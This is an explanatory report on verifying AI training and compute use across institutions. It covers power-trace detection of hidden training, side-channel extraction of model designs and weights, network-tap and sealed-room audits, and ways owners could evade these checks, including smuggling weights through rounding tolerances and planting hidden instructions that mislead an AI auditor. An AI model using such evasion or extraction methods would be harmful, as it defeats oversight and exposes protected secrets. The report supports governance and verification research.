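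The same arithmetic works against the owner, whose legitimate projects also consist of thousands of jobs. In *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026) argue that institutions mostly need to hide facts about themselves, such as their research strategy, technical capability or whether they took part in a project. An institution may contribute millions of related records, and a privacy guarantee for each record then becomes too weak to protect the institution as a whole.

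They illustrate this with an imaginary partnership in which a hospital, a university, a company and a national laboratory train a model together. The hospital's patient records never leave its own computers, the system hides the hospital's contribution from the central server, and the finished model passes its privacy tests. A partner could still infer that a hospital with a certain kind of patient took part in a given period, using the timing of the training rounds, the public list of members and the model's output.

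## Experiments on AI chips: how coarse a power reading still detects training

A chip's power draw varies with the work it is doing, so it reveals much of the timing of training rounds. Engineers call a physical trace like this, measurable from outside the chip, a side channel. A verifier could use it to detect a hidden training run, but it could also help a spy learn how a model is built. A coarser reading can help only if it hides the model's design from the spy while still letting the verifier detect training.

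AI models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In inference, the chip passes tokens forward through the layers of the model to produce an answer. In training, it repeats a cycle:

1. The forward pass produces a prediction, as in inference.
2. The backward pass works out how each weight should change. It takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.
3. The optimiser update changes the weights. The chip spends most of this phase moving numbers in and out of memory, so it does less arithmetic and draws less power.

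Training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that an owner can move this energy use around but can't eliminate it without giving up training. But a meter doesn't count tokens, and a data centre that runs inference on three times as many tokens uses about as much energy as one that trains. The pattern of power draw over time is more informative than the total.

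In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same step and then exchange results before any can start the next. About once a second, their power draw rises together while they calculate and falls while they communicate. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use published figures in which calculation takes 55–80% of each cycle and power drops by roughly 30% for the rest. Inference has no shared rhythm, because users send requests at irregular times and the system regroups them at every step.

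### From ten million readings a second to one

The most precise measurements come from a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a magnetic probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 ordinary recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other computing, such as sorting numbers or copying data. The AI recordings came from 17 openly available models with 4 to 21 billion weights.

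They then built a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into the three types, and tested it on models whose recordings it had not learned from. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for labelling every recording as training.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested the classifier on thinned-out recordings. Five of the nine sampling rates they tried show the pattern:

| Readings per second | Accuracy |
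|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% |
| 610,000 | 96.8% |
| 153,000 | 94.9% |
| 76,000 | 92.1% |
| 38,000 | 94.6% |

Discarding 255 of every 256 readings lowered the score by two percentage points. The dip at 76,000 suggests some of the variation between rows is due to chance. The extra readings added little because almost all the variation in power was below 20,000 cycles per second, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200.

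But 38,000 readings a second is still far more than an ordinary electricity meter takes, so this experiment can't show how a slow meter would perform. The probe also responds only to changes in current, so it could not measure average power. In the inference recordings, the models only processed prompts and did not generate text.

A classifier that is accurate on one set of recordings may not be accurate on another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from an H200. One version mislabelled 2.4% of harmless prompt-reading as training, and the other mislabelled all of it. The recording equipment was set up differently, which may explain part of the failure, but a verifier could have the same problem.

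Rahman and Tajdari took only one reading a second, from nine counters built into the chip. Besides power, the counters report temperature, how busy the chip is, its memory use, its clock speeds and how much data is moving in and out. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, ranging from a laptop part to the B200 used in data centres. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at judging whether a 30-second stretch was training, and almost as accurate with five-second stretches. When they tested it on a model of chip left out of the data it learned from, accuracy was above 99%. That was probably an easier test, since the classifier had learned from many of the same workloads on other chips.

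These two experiments don't show that slow readings are as good as fast ones. Rahman and Tajdari used nine signals while Gargiulo and Kulp used one, and a counter for memory use may reveal what a power reading can't. The counters also report through software that the chip's owner controls. Rahman and Tajdari state that their result holds only if the hardware prevents the owner from forging the readings. An external probe avoids this problem, but the verifier has to get it into the building and protect it there.

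The classifier also flagged 3.06% of the stretches without training. A day contains 2,880 half-minute stretches, so a chip doing only permitted work would produce about 88 false alarms a day. If 1% of all stretches were training, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. A verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for each flag, but will then miss more training.

### A meter for the whole building

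A meter on the building's power supply is less intrusive than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham had no recordings from such a meter, so they simulated them, using a published model of training and their own model of inference. The main job, either training or inference, took up 90% of the AI computing power, and several small training jobs ran in the background. The detector works as follows:

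1. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strongly the power pulses at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
2. It searches for a frequency that stands out in frame after frame, and allows it to drift slowly. The pulse of a real run drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip.
3. It raises an alarm if this frequency stands out more than it would in 99% of simulations where the main job is inference.

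At two or more readings a second, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It had to follow the drift in the pulse's frequency, because a simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs when the pulse was steady but only 23% when it wandered by about 0.4 cycles per second.

Below two readings a second, performance collapsed. At one reading a second, the detector caught 33% of runs, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance. Averaging has a similar effect. If each reading is the average over τ seconds, a pulse of *f* cycles per second shrinks to a fraction

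|sin(π*f*τ)/(π*f*τ)|

of its true size. For one cycle per second, half-second averages preserve 64% of the pulse. One-second averages remove it completely, because each one covers a whole cycle of high and low power. In the simulation, one-second averaging cut detection to 32% even with 20 readings a second.

An hourly power figure would therefore hide the pulse from the verifier as well as from a spy, leaving the verifier with only the total energy. Slightly less precise readings would detect training almost as well, but readings spaced further apart than the length of one training step would lose nearly all of that ability. The exact limit depends on the equipment. Many meters filter out fast changes before recording, and one with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range of frequencies.

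The 96% figure depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues did not check their model of inference against real measurements. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, the training pulse they measured was only about 0.4% of the power draw, because one chip has no others to wait for. They expect a much stronger pulse when many chips work in step, but have not yet measured it from outside a real facility.

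A regular pulse also doesn't prove that a facility is training a model. The A100's power management produced an oscillation of 0.31–0.45 cycles per second, and some large batches of inference repeat on a regular schedule. If the rule permits small training runs, the detector may find a permitted run. Even in the simulation, a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this by combining evidence from successive windows, which left three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run.

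In these studies, deliberate disguise made some training harder to detect, though it usually slowed the training or made it less efficient.

### What the same readings reveal about a model

An owner who allows such measurements may expose the model's architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of its layers. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues recovered this kind of information from the magnetic field near a chip. *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, reports that an attack called ModelSpy can extract a complete architecture from several metres away, using the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that ModelSpy reconstructs the layers with up to 97.6% accuracy.

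The weights are more valuable than the architecture, and harder to extract. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that used emissions from Nvidia chips to recover weights from convolutional layers, a type common in image recognition. *Kraken* (2026) extracts weights by mapping a chip to find the parts that leak, then measuring close to them. Its analysis of what a language model leaks at a greater distance is only exploratory. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights by analysing power draw is harder than people think. These attacks are a reason to keep antennas away from chips, but they do not show that someone could copy a leading model using a meter on a building's power supply.

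Slow readings can also leak information. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded only power and temperature, seven times a second, while an Nvidia A40 chip ran inference on published language models. They made 100 two-minute recordings of each of eight models from four families and trained a classifier on most of the recordings. On the rest, it identified the right family 89% of the time on average. Always guessing the largest family would have been right half the time. Within the two families with more than one model, it then correctly identified the number of layers or attention heads (parallel units within a layer) every time.

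This tests recognition, because the classifier was trained on recordings of every model it had to identify. It would have no recordings of a rival's unreleased model. Still, the result shows that a reading too slow to follow individual operations can reveal a model's size, because bigger models draw more power and heat the chip faster.

It also casts doubt on Rahman and Tajdari's claim that their counters preserve privacy because they do not give access to weights, training data or settings. Chaudhuri and colleagues inferred design details from two of the same counters. The team wanted to take one reading a second, as Rahman and Tajdari did, but their setup could not take fewer than seven, so we don't know how much someone could learn at the slower rate.

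When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the leak, Nvidia replied that users should turn off such counters where security matters most, for instance in confidential computing. This would protect the owner but also disable Rahman and Tajdari's check.

### The missing comparison

We looked for a study that measures both detection and leakage on AI chips at several levels of precision, but have not found one so far. The experiments we found either try to catch forbidden training or test what a spy could learn from the readings. They also use different chips, sensors and models, so we can't combine their results into one curve.

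Research on household electricity meters comes closest. *Quantifying the Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Direct Load Control Programs* (Dong, Cárdenas and colleagues, 2014) simulated an electricity company that switches 1,000 air conditioners on and off to match the supply of power. The longer the time between readings, the less accurately the company controlled the load.

They then calculated how well a spy could guess a household's income group from an hour of readings. They measured privacy by the error rate of the best possible guesser, so the result does not depend on the spy's method. Someone with no readings would always guess the middle group, which contains 43% of American households, and be wrong 57% of the time. With a reading every minute, the spy did much better, but the advantage shrank quickly as the interval between readings grew.

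The calculation assumes each reading is independent of the one before, which is unrealistic for a home where the oven stays on for an hour. But the study measures usefulness and privacy on the same scale, so a company could weigh both when choosing an interval. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) describes a related result, in which software that identifies individual appliances does much worse once readings are too infrequent compared with how long the appliance runs.

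The same reasoning gives some hope that a coarse check could work on AI chips. The work on each layer takes much less time than a whole training step, so a meter that takes two readings a second could detect the steps without showing what happens inside them. The average power and the length of a step may still reveal something about the size of the model and the cluster.

Existing data could start to fill this gap. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, labelled with the name of the model, so a researcher could try to identify the model at each of their nine sampling rates and compare the results with the accuracy of detection. This would show whether leakage falls faster than detection as sampling slows, though only for one chip and fairly small models, and only at rates faster than a building's meter.

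### How much computation a perfect meter could miss

Some rules limit the amount of computation, so a verifier also needs to know how much took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work a chip could do without using a suspicious amount of electricity. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the verifier has confirmed in some other way that the declared work took place in the declared number format. The format matters because chips use less energy when they work with shorter numbers.

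Suppose the owner declares *C* operations and secretly carries out *H* more. In simplified notation, the meter reads a total energy of

*E* = *rC* + *qH* + *B*,

where *r* is the energy per declared operation, *q* the energy per hidden operation, and *B* the background energy that the chip uses anyway. The verifier knows *E* and *C* but can only put limits on *r*, *q* and *B*. The energy per operation varies with the values that the chip multiplies, for example, and with its voltage.

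The verifier has no grounds for an alarm if declared work alone could explain the reading:

*E* ≤ *r*ₘₐₓ*C* + *B*ₘₐₓ.

Combining the two formulas, and giving every unknown the value that leaves most room for hidden work, yields

*H* ≤ [(*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ)*C* + *B*ₘₐₓ − *B*ₘᵢₙ]/*q*ₘᵢₙ.

Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If declared work uses a share *h* of the chip's capacity, hidden work can use at most 1 − *h* of its time.

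Kimpson and colleagues measured the unknowns on an A100. Energy per declared operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the cheapest hidden operation took 0.51 picojoules, and background power varied by 41.2 watts. The chip can also run hidden work twice as fast as declared work if it uses shorter numbers. As multiples of the chip's declared capacity, the two limits on hidden work are then approximately

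2.14*h* + 0.26 (energy) and 2(1 − *h*) (time).

As the amount of declared work increases, the time limit falls, but the energy limit rises because the work's energy use becomes more uncertain. The two limits cross at *h* = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. So in the worst case, even a perfect power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in the declared format.

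The upper bound of 1.16 may be too pessimistic because it assumes the worst value for every unknown at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues ran hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity without using more energy than the declared work could explain. The true limit for this chip should therefore lie between 0.41 and 1.16.

A more accurate meter would not lower the bound, since the calculation already assumes a perfect one. The uncertainty is about how much energy each operation uses, which can't be determined from the total. More frequent readings might help, because real chips can't change their power draw in arbitrary ways, but the calculation does not use timing.

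### What cooperation adds

Kimpson and colleagues show how far the bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of this table includes the conditions in the rows above it:

| Additional condition | Hidden work not ruled out |
|---|---|
| Perfect meter, declared work and number format confirmed | 1.16 |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two realistic AI workloads | 0.071 |
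| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

Only the reduction from 1.16 to 0.34 comes from the owner's cooperation. The verifier can run the declared work on its own chips and measure how much energy it uses, instead of allowing for the whole range of possible values. The bound is 0.34 if the verifier's chips match the owner's to within about 0.05 picojoules per operation. With a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which might arise between different makes of chip, it would be about 0.54.

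Re-running the work also requires the verifier to know the clock speed of the owner's chip, because the voltage depends on it. Nobody has a deployable way to observe the clock speed yet. Without it, the bound stays at about 1, so for now re-running would gain the verifier little in this calculation.

The last two rows are assumptions about what the owner is hiding and the state of the chip. Both are plausible for someone secretly training a useful model, but the verifier can't confirm the first from the meter, so the final figure of 0.059 describes a favourable case and isn't guaranteed. It also applies to a single chip, and Kimpson and colleagues have not extended it to a whole facility. If the same share held for 100,000 chips, the hidden work could equal the full output of 5,900 of them.

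Even with these reservations, the calculation, and especially the time limit, shows that cooperation can be worth more than precision. Under that limit, if the owner can prove that declared work took up 90% of a chip's capacity, hidden work can't exceed 0.2 of capacity, whatever the meter reads. This is hard to prove in practice because chips rarely reach their advertised speed. The fastest declared-format tests by Kimpson and colleagues reached 79% of it, which would leave a limit of 0.42, still well below 1.16.

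A verifier that insists on a more intrusive meter may therefore lose more than it gains if the owner responds by withholding the records needed to re-run jobs. Cooperation still carries a risk for the owner, because re-running a job requires its code and data, which reveal far more than a power reading unless a secure facility keeps them from the verifier.

### Comparing a chip with its own declared work

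Kimpson's experiment tests whether a chip is doing only the work its owner declared, rather than whether it is training. The verifier first records the chip doing each kind of declared work, then watches for anything that looks different. The verifier needs no examples of forbidden training, but the owner must provide access and an honest list of jobs.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, with about 200,000 readings a second. The model had only 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. The check works as follows:

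1. A program learns the pattern of declared work from one set of recordings.
2. A second set fixes a threshold that about 5% of declared stretches would exceed.
3. The program then scores overlapping five-second stretches of new readings, one every second, and raises an alarm when three out of five in a row exceed the threshold.

On the test day, the program detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had placed within declared inference. They lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, based on only 141 episodes because an alarm was already on when the other 47 began.

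The program raised one false alarm during more than eight hours of idling and none while the chip generated text. But the chip generated text for less than half an hour, so the true rate during text generation could be as high as six false alarms an hour. The chip did no prompt-reading on the test day.

These results depend on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice. In another variation, the program learned only from text generation, but the recordings that fixed the threshold also included idling. This raised the threshold so far that the program missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms that might have warned the verifier.

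An owner could cause the same silent failure on purpose by corrupting the reference. Kimpson compares this with the problem of showing that a warhead template is genuine. The verifier therefore has to control how the recordings are made, then test the system with work known to be training. In the silent failure above, the program flagged only 0.17% of such training, against 100% when it worked properly. But Kimpson found that a corrupted system can pass this test and still miss other training.

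A single visit may not be enough to make a good reference. In a smaller trial, a reference from a few minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions, which gives the verifier more access and disrupts the owner more.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran ordinary computing jobs that were not on the list, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. A company that serves many models would have to declare all of them, along with any other computing, and keep the list up to date. That list is also collateral information, and an owner might be less willing to disclose it than the power readings.

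## Designs for checking AI training and compute records without copying them

To check an owner's list of jobs, a verifier needs records that the owner can't rewrite. Those records contain code, training data and customers' conversations, so the owner won't want to hand over a copy. Researchers have proposed several ways to check without one, from a report that a training run passed a certain size to systems that record everything but show the verifier almost none of it. Many of the parts exist, but the complete systems are still proposals.

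### Reports above a compute threshold

Some laws already use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above the same threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

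These rules rely on the developer's own arithmetic, which a rival state would want to check. Take the imaginary laboratory that trained a model on 18,400 chips for 98 days, using 6 × 10²⁵ operations. At an advertised speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chips could have carried out

18,400 × 98 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

operations in that time. Inspectors who know only the number of chips and the dates therefore can't confirm that the run stayed below 10²⁶. They could do so if both sides agreed that no training run reaches more than 64% of the advertised speed, but Kimpson and colleagues got 79% out of a single older chip in a test.

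To enforce a threshold on single training runs, a verifier has to watch every combination of chips that could together exceed it, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out. The paper divides this work into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips as they enter service, and finding undeclared chips. The inventory this requires may reveal a country's entire stock of computing power, even if the verifier learns little about a run beyond the fact that it passed 10²⁶ operations.

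Research on new training methods is harder to detect this way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research that leave much of a physical trace, and that research needs relatively few chips. It suggests protecting whistleblowers and monitoring what researchers publish, much as the IAEA studies scientific literature for its nuclear safeguards.

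### Placing a chip in a region

A location check can show roughly where a chip is without giving an address. Scher and Thiergart consider chips that exchange messages with outside servers, which measure how long each reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the question, the chip is at most

100 × *t* km

away, because the signal has to go there and back. A reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 km of the server, or within 600 km if the owner somehow uses a link as fast as light in empty space.

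A chip can prove that it is near a trusted server by replying quickly. Its owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, though it could be in Malaysia. The chip also has to sign its replies with a secret key so that another computer near the server can't answer for it, but anyone who extracts the key can use it to sign replies from another computer.

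This precision is enough for an export rule that bans certain chips from a whole country, but would not be for a treaty between the United States and China, because an undeclared data centre could be a few kilometres from a declared one. Regular replies also show when each chip is switched on, and Daley warns that patterns of outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is.

China objected to location checks before they were in general use. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to require these checks on advanced chips sold abroad. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the chip maker Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features.

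Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that building in remote controls would give hackers a way in. It did not object to optional software that the customer controls. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had developed such software, which can estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers.

China's objection probably had little to do with precision, since a chip's region is about the least a location check can reveal. The checks were meant to enforce export controls against China, and a Chinese buyer could not confirm that the chip did nothing else. A vaguer location would not have solved either problem. Nvidia's optional software gives customers more control, but a smuggler can decline to install it.

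### Recording everything and examining a sample

At the other extreme, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working paper, June 2026; a version appeared on the forum LessWrong) proposes to record every job that leaves a trace on the network. Cankaya argues that there is no need for chips that both sides trust. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which one government works with all its companies to cheat and the other works with all its companies to steal secrets.

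The system first records the evidence:

1. A customer's request enters a group of a few hundred chips through an optical fibre, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap receives a copy of all this traffic.
2. The tap computes a hash for each group of packets, the small units in which networks send data. It does not interpret the contents or separate one file from the next.
3. The hashes pass through a relay that the owner controls. The relay converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends the hashes out on its own schedule. This removes any message that someone has hidden in the light or its timing.
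4. The owner receives a copy of what the tap sent and can check that it contains only hashes. The tap receives a copy of what the relay sent, so the verifier can check that nobody altered the hashes.
5. The owner stores the original traffic and writes a list showing which hashes belong to which jobs.

The verifier can challenge these records at any later time:

1. It picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed room in the owner's building, through a link that carries signals only inwards.
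2. The owner supplies the traffic behind those hashes, along with the model and other details needed to repeat the job.
3. At least three computers check the traffic against the hashes. The owner trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last, and their parts come from different suppliers.
4. Each computer repeats the job and compares the result with the record. It can pass the heavy work to a fast AI chip that nobody trusts, but it withholds the recorded answer so that a rigged chip can't just return it.
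5. Software tests the job against the rules, for example whether it was training or inference and whether the model was on an approved list.
6. If the computers agree, a result leaves the room and both sides see it. By default it contains only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If there is a violation, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

An owner who can't produce the right data fails the check. If repeating the job gives a different answer, the owner may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties have to investigate. They also investigate if the computers give different results, and in that case no result leaves the room.

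| Stage | What the verifier sees | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Installation and guarding | The building, the cables and who comes and goes | Anything that inspectors notice and remember |
| Recording | Hashes | The volume of traffic, and short texts that someone can guess |
| Optional labels | "Prompt completion" or "file download" | How the mix of work changes over time |
| Check in the sealed room | Nothing | Hidden signals from the verifier's own computer |
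| Result | The hashes in question and whether there was a problem | One bit for each fault that someone causes on purpose |

The sealed room poses the greatest risk to the owner because the verifier's computer handles model weights and customer data there. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. But the room may need only three racks of equipment, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

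Harack and colleagues (2025) would put this stage in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A single shared centre means fewer rooms to guard, but the owner has to send secret data out of the building. Cankaya prefers an arrangement in which the data never leave, even in encrypted form, but every monitored site then needs its own room, and secrets could escape from any of them.

The verifier may also have secrets to protect. Harack gives the example of a test for dangerous biological knowledge, which might contain such knowledge. A developer who sees the test in advance could also train a model to pass it. Both sides can read the program that runs a test, but if the questions are secret, the owner can't tell whether one was chosen to extract a trade secret. Restricting the output to yes or no limits how much the verifier learns, but the verifier can still use the questions to target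 specific information.

### Guessing texts and smuggling results

Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the text, but a verifier can hash likely texts and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate how long a text must be to withstand this search. A language model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, and a specialised chip can compute at most about 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. That is enough to try every three-token sequence and about a third of all four-token sequences.

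Real text is more predictable. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, the same chip could guess sequences of almost seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each hashed piece, or hashing 100 packets at once.

Ten tokens may be too few to prevent guessing by a verifier with a good language model. If the model narrows each token to ten likely candidates, there are only 10¹⁰ combinations, which the chip could try in a fraction of a second. Unpredictable details in the hashed data, such as timestamps, would make guessing harder. Hashing 100 packets together is safer, because even with one token in each packet there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. But it also makes the check coarser, because the verifier can then only ask for whole groups of packets.

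An owner who has secretly trained a model may want to smuggle it out through the monitored cables. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, so a verifier who reruns a job may not get exactly the same answer. If the verifier tolerates small differences, the owner can hide data in them.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would allow about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the owner could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes the chips are fully busy and the owner controls every answer. Faking hardware failures would send only about 1,000 bits a day.

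The remedy is to repeat each job exactly. Cankaya argues that this is possible if the owner records the type of chip, the weights, the software, how the chips shared the work and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes during inference. A less precise record would make smuggling easier, and the extra detail goes only to the sealed room.

### What engineers have built

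Cankaya and colleagues describe their device for hashing a cluster's traffic as conceptual and have not built it in hardware. The only speed they measured was about 39 million bits a second, in a simulation written in Python, a programming language not known for being fast. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion bits a second, about 2,600 times as much.

Dedicated hardware should be able to close this gap. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from published results that part of a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 billion bits a second. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

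They also estimated the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 chips. In the worst case, each year the verifier would store 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of hashes and the owner would store 1,260 petabytes of traffic. Hard drives for the owner's share would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Sending several tokens in each packet and compressing the data would greatly reduce the total storage.

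Cankaya's working paper lists earlier work on the other parts:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying traffic | Commercial taps, including 60 devices at the German stock exchange | Tests on the fastest links inside AI clusters |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | A device that Rice University researchers built from a programmable network switch | A version with its logic fixed in hardware |
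| Repeating jobs exactly | Cankaya's software, which reproduced the output of a model with 4 billion weights | An efficient version |
| Controlling what leaves the room | A prototype that checks a processor's work before releasing the result | A system for several parties that distrust one another |
| Checking memory | First experiments by the engineering firm Amodo | Proof that a timed test can tell one server's memory from another's |

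Memory checks reveal unusually little. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it had no room for a hidden model at that moment. The verifier learns the size and speed of the memory but nothing about the owner's work.

The timing matters because a cheater could store the random data on another machine. Reading local memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. The check also interrupts normal work. Cankaya expects filling the working memory of a group of servers to take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives to take hours.

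### Mathematical proofs and AI auditors

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed room, because the verifier's equipment would never handle the owner's data. But as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* notes, even a perfect proof reveals the information in the claim being proved, so the parties still have to decide which questions the verifier may ask.

Random sampling makes the amount of computation more manageable. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had correctly processed 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,200 checks would take one chip about 30 days, or 30 chips one day. Leading models are much larger, so checking them would take more computation.

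The proofs have technical limits too. They work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proven calculation may differ slightly from the original. Most systems hide the weights but reveal the architecture. Cankaya mentions a newer method that hides the architecture except for its approximate size, but it works on image-recognition networks.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses language model training. A developer commits to a model and proves how well it performs on public text. The proof should fail if the developer substitutes different weights, changes the declared architecture or claims a better score than the model achieves. An auditor can check the proof without repeating the computation. But a proof about a declared model can't rule out undeclared ones, so the verifier still needs to account for the remaining chips.

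Some rules are hard to turn into equations because they concern meaning, such as whether a company uses a model for fraud. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes that an AI auditor read private files inside protected hardware. As Cankaya describes it, the auditor answers each question only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The system also limits the number of questions, which keeps leakage to about 80 bits per session.

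An answer chosen from four options reveals at most two bits, so an 80-bit limit allows 40 fully informative questions. Eighty bits is far too little to copy a model's weights, but it could be enough to learn the main choices behind a training method. The limit applies to each session, so the parties also need to cap the number of sessions.

The protected hardware is another weakness if the verifier is a rival state, for the reasons Harack gives for doubting that confidential computing would hold up against the great powers. One version of the system also sends some of the data to the company that supplies the AI model. The files could also contain hidden instructions that mislead the auditor.

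### Detailed records or several weaker checks

Cankaya doubts that coarse totals, such as the amount of training compute, can verify rules like these:

- Models must reason in text that people can read.
- Developers must register models during and after training.
- Nobody may deploy a model before it has passed agreed tests.
- Nobody may use models for certain purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns.

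A company that broke all of these rules could use the same amount of compute as one that broke none. Cankaya considers the last rule the hardest to check, because an approved model would be running on declared chips. A system that can detect violations of that rule should also be able to detect hidden training. If records are detailed, a cheat also has to worry that they will be checked with tests nobody has invented yet.

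Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one approach fails, the others may still catch a violation. Baker and colleagues stress that many of the technologies still need to be built or tested, and that the system needs safeguards against abuse.

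An example with invented numbers illustrates the appeal of this. Suppose each of six independent checks catches a violation 40% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one check is enough | 95% | 5.9% |
| At least two checks must agree | 77% | 0.15% |

Requiring two checks to agree reduces false alarms by a factor of 40 and still catches three quarters of violations. These figures don't hold if one trick can defeat several checks at once. More checks may also expose more secrets, because an analyst can combine what each reveals.

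Harack favours starting with what is available, arguing that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models and that the parties could build stronger systems for state secrets over the following years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which adds short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware, is not yet feasible.

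The two camps overlap. Baker and colleagues include network taps among their approaches, and Cankaya combines taps with memory checks, guards and sensors. Cankaya also argues that verification doesn't have to be perfect, because a state won't cheat in secret if the chance of being caught times the harm from being caught exceeds the gain. But a state could rehearse on a copy of the equipment and cheat only once its method worked reliably.

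Much of the remaining disagreement is about which rules to check. Totals can show whether a country is keeping to a limit on training compute, if the verifier knows about nearly all the chips, but not what people use a model for. Governments that want an agreement soon have reason to choose rules that coarse checks can verify, while governments worried about particular uses will need detailed records and a sealed room that both sides trust.

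### Daley's feedback loop

Daley doubts that better technology will settle this, because solving one verification problem can make another worse. In the example of a treaty that requires advance notice of large training runs, a jointly run office would compare reports of chip use with inventories and ask for access if they didn't match. Daley expects the following cycle:

1. A state fears that the reports will reveal its secrets, so it restricts them.
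2. The other state becomes less certain that the first is complying.
3. Better analysis extracts more from the restricted reports. This helps detection, but it also makes it harder to predict which secrets the reports will expose.
4. The inspected state prepares for the worst case and becomes more reluctant to share.
5. Politicians who oppose the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

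A better monitor can make agreement harder. Even a narrow report, combined with satellite images, hiring records and data on power use, could help an analyst work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems will be able to infer from data the verifier keeps.

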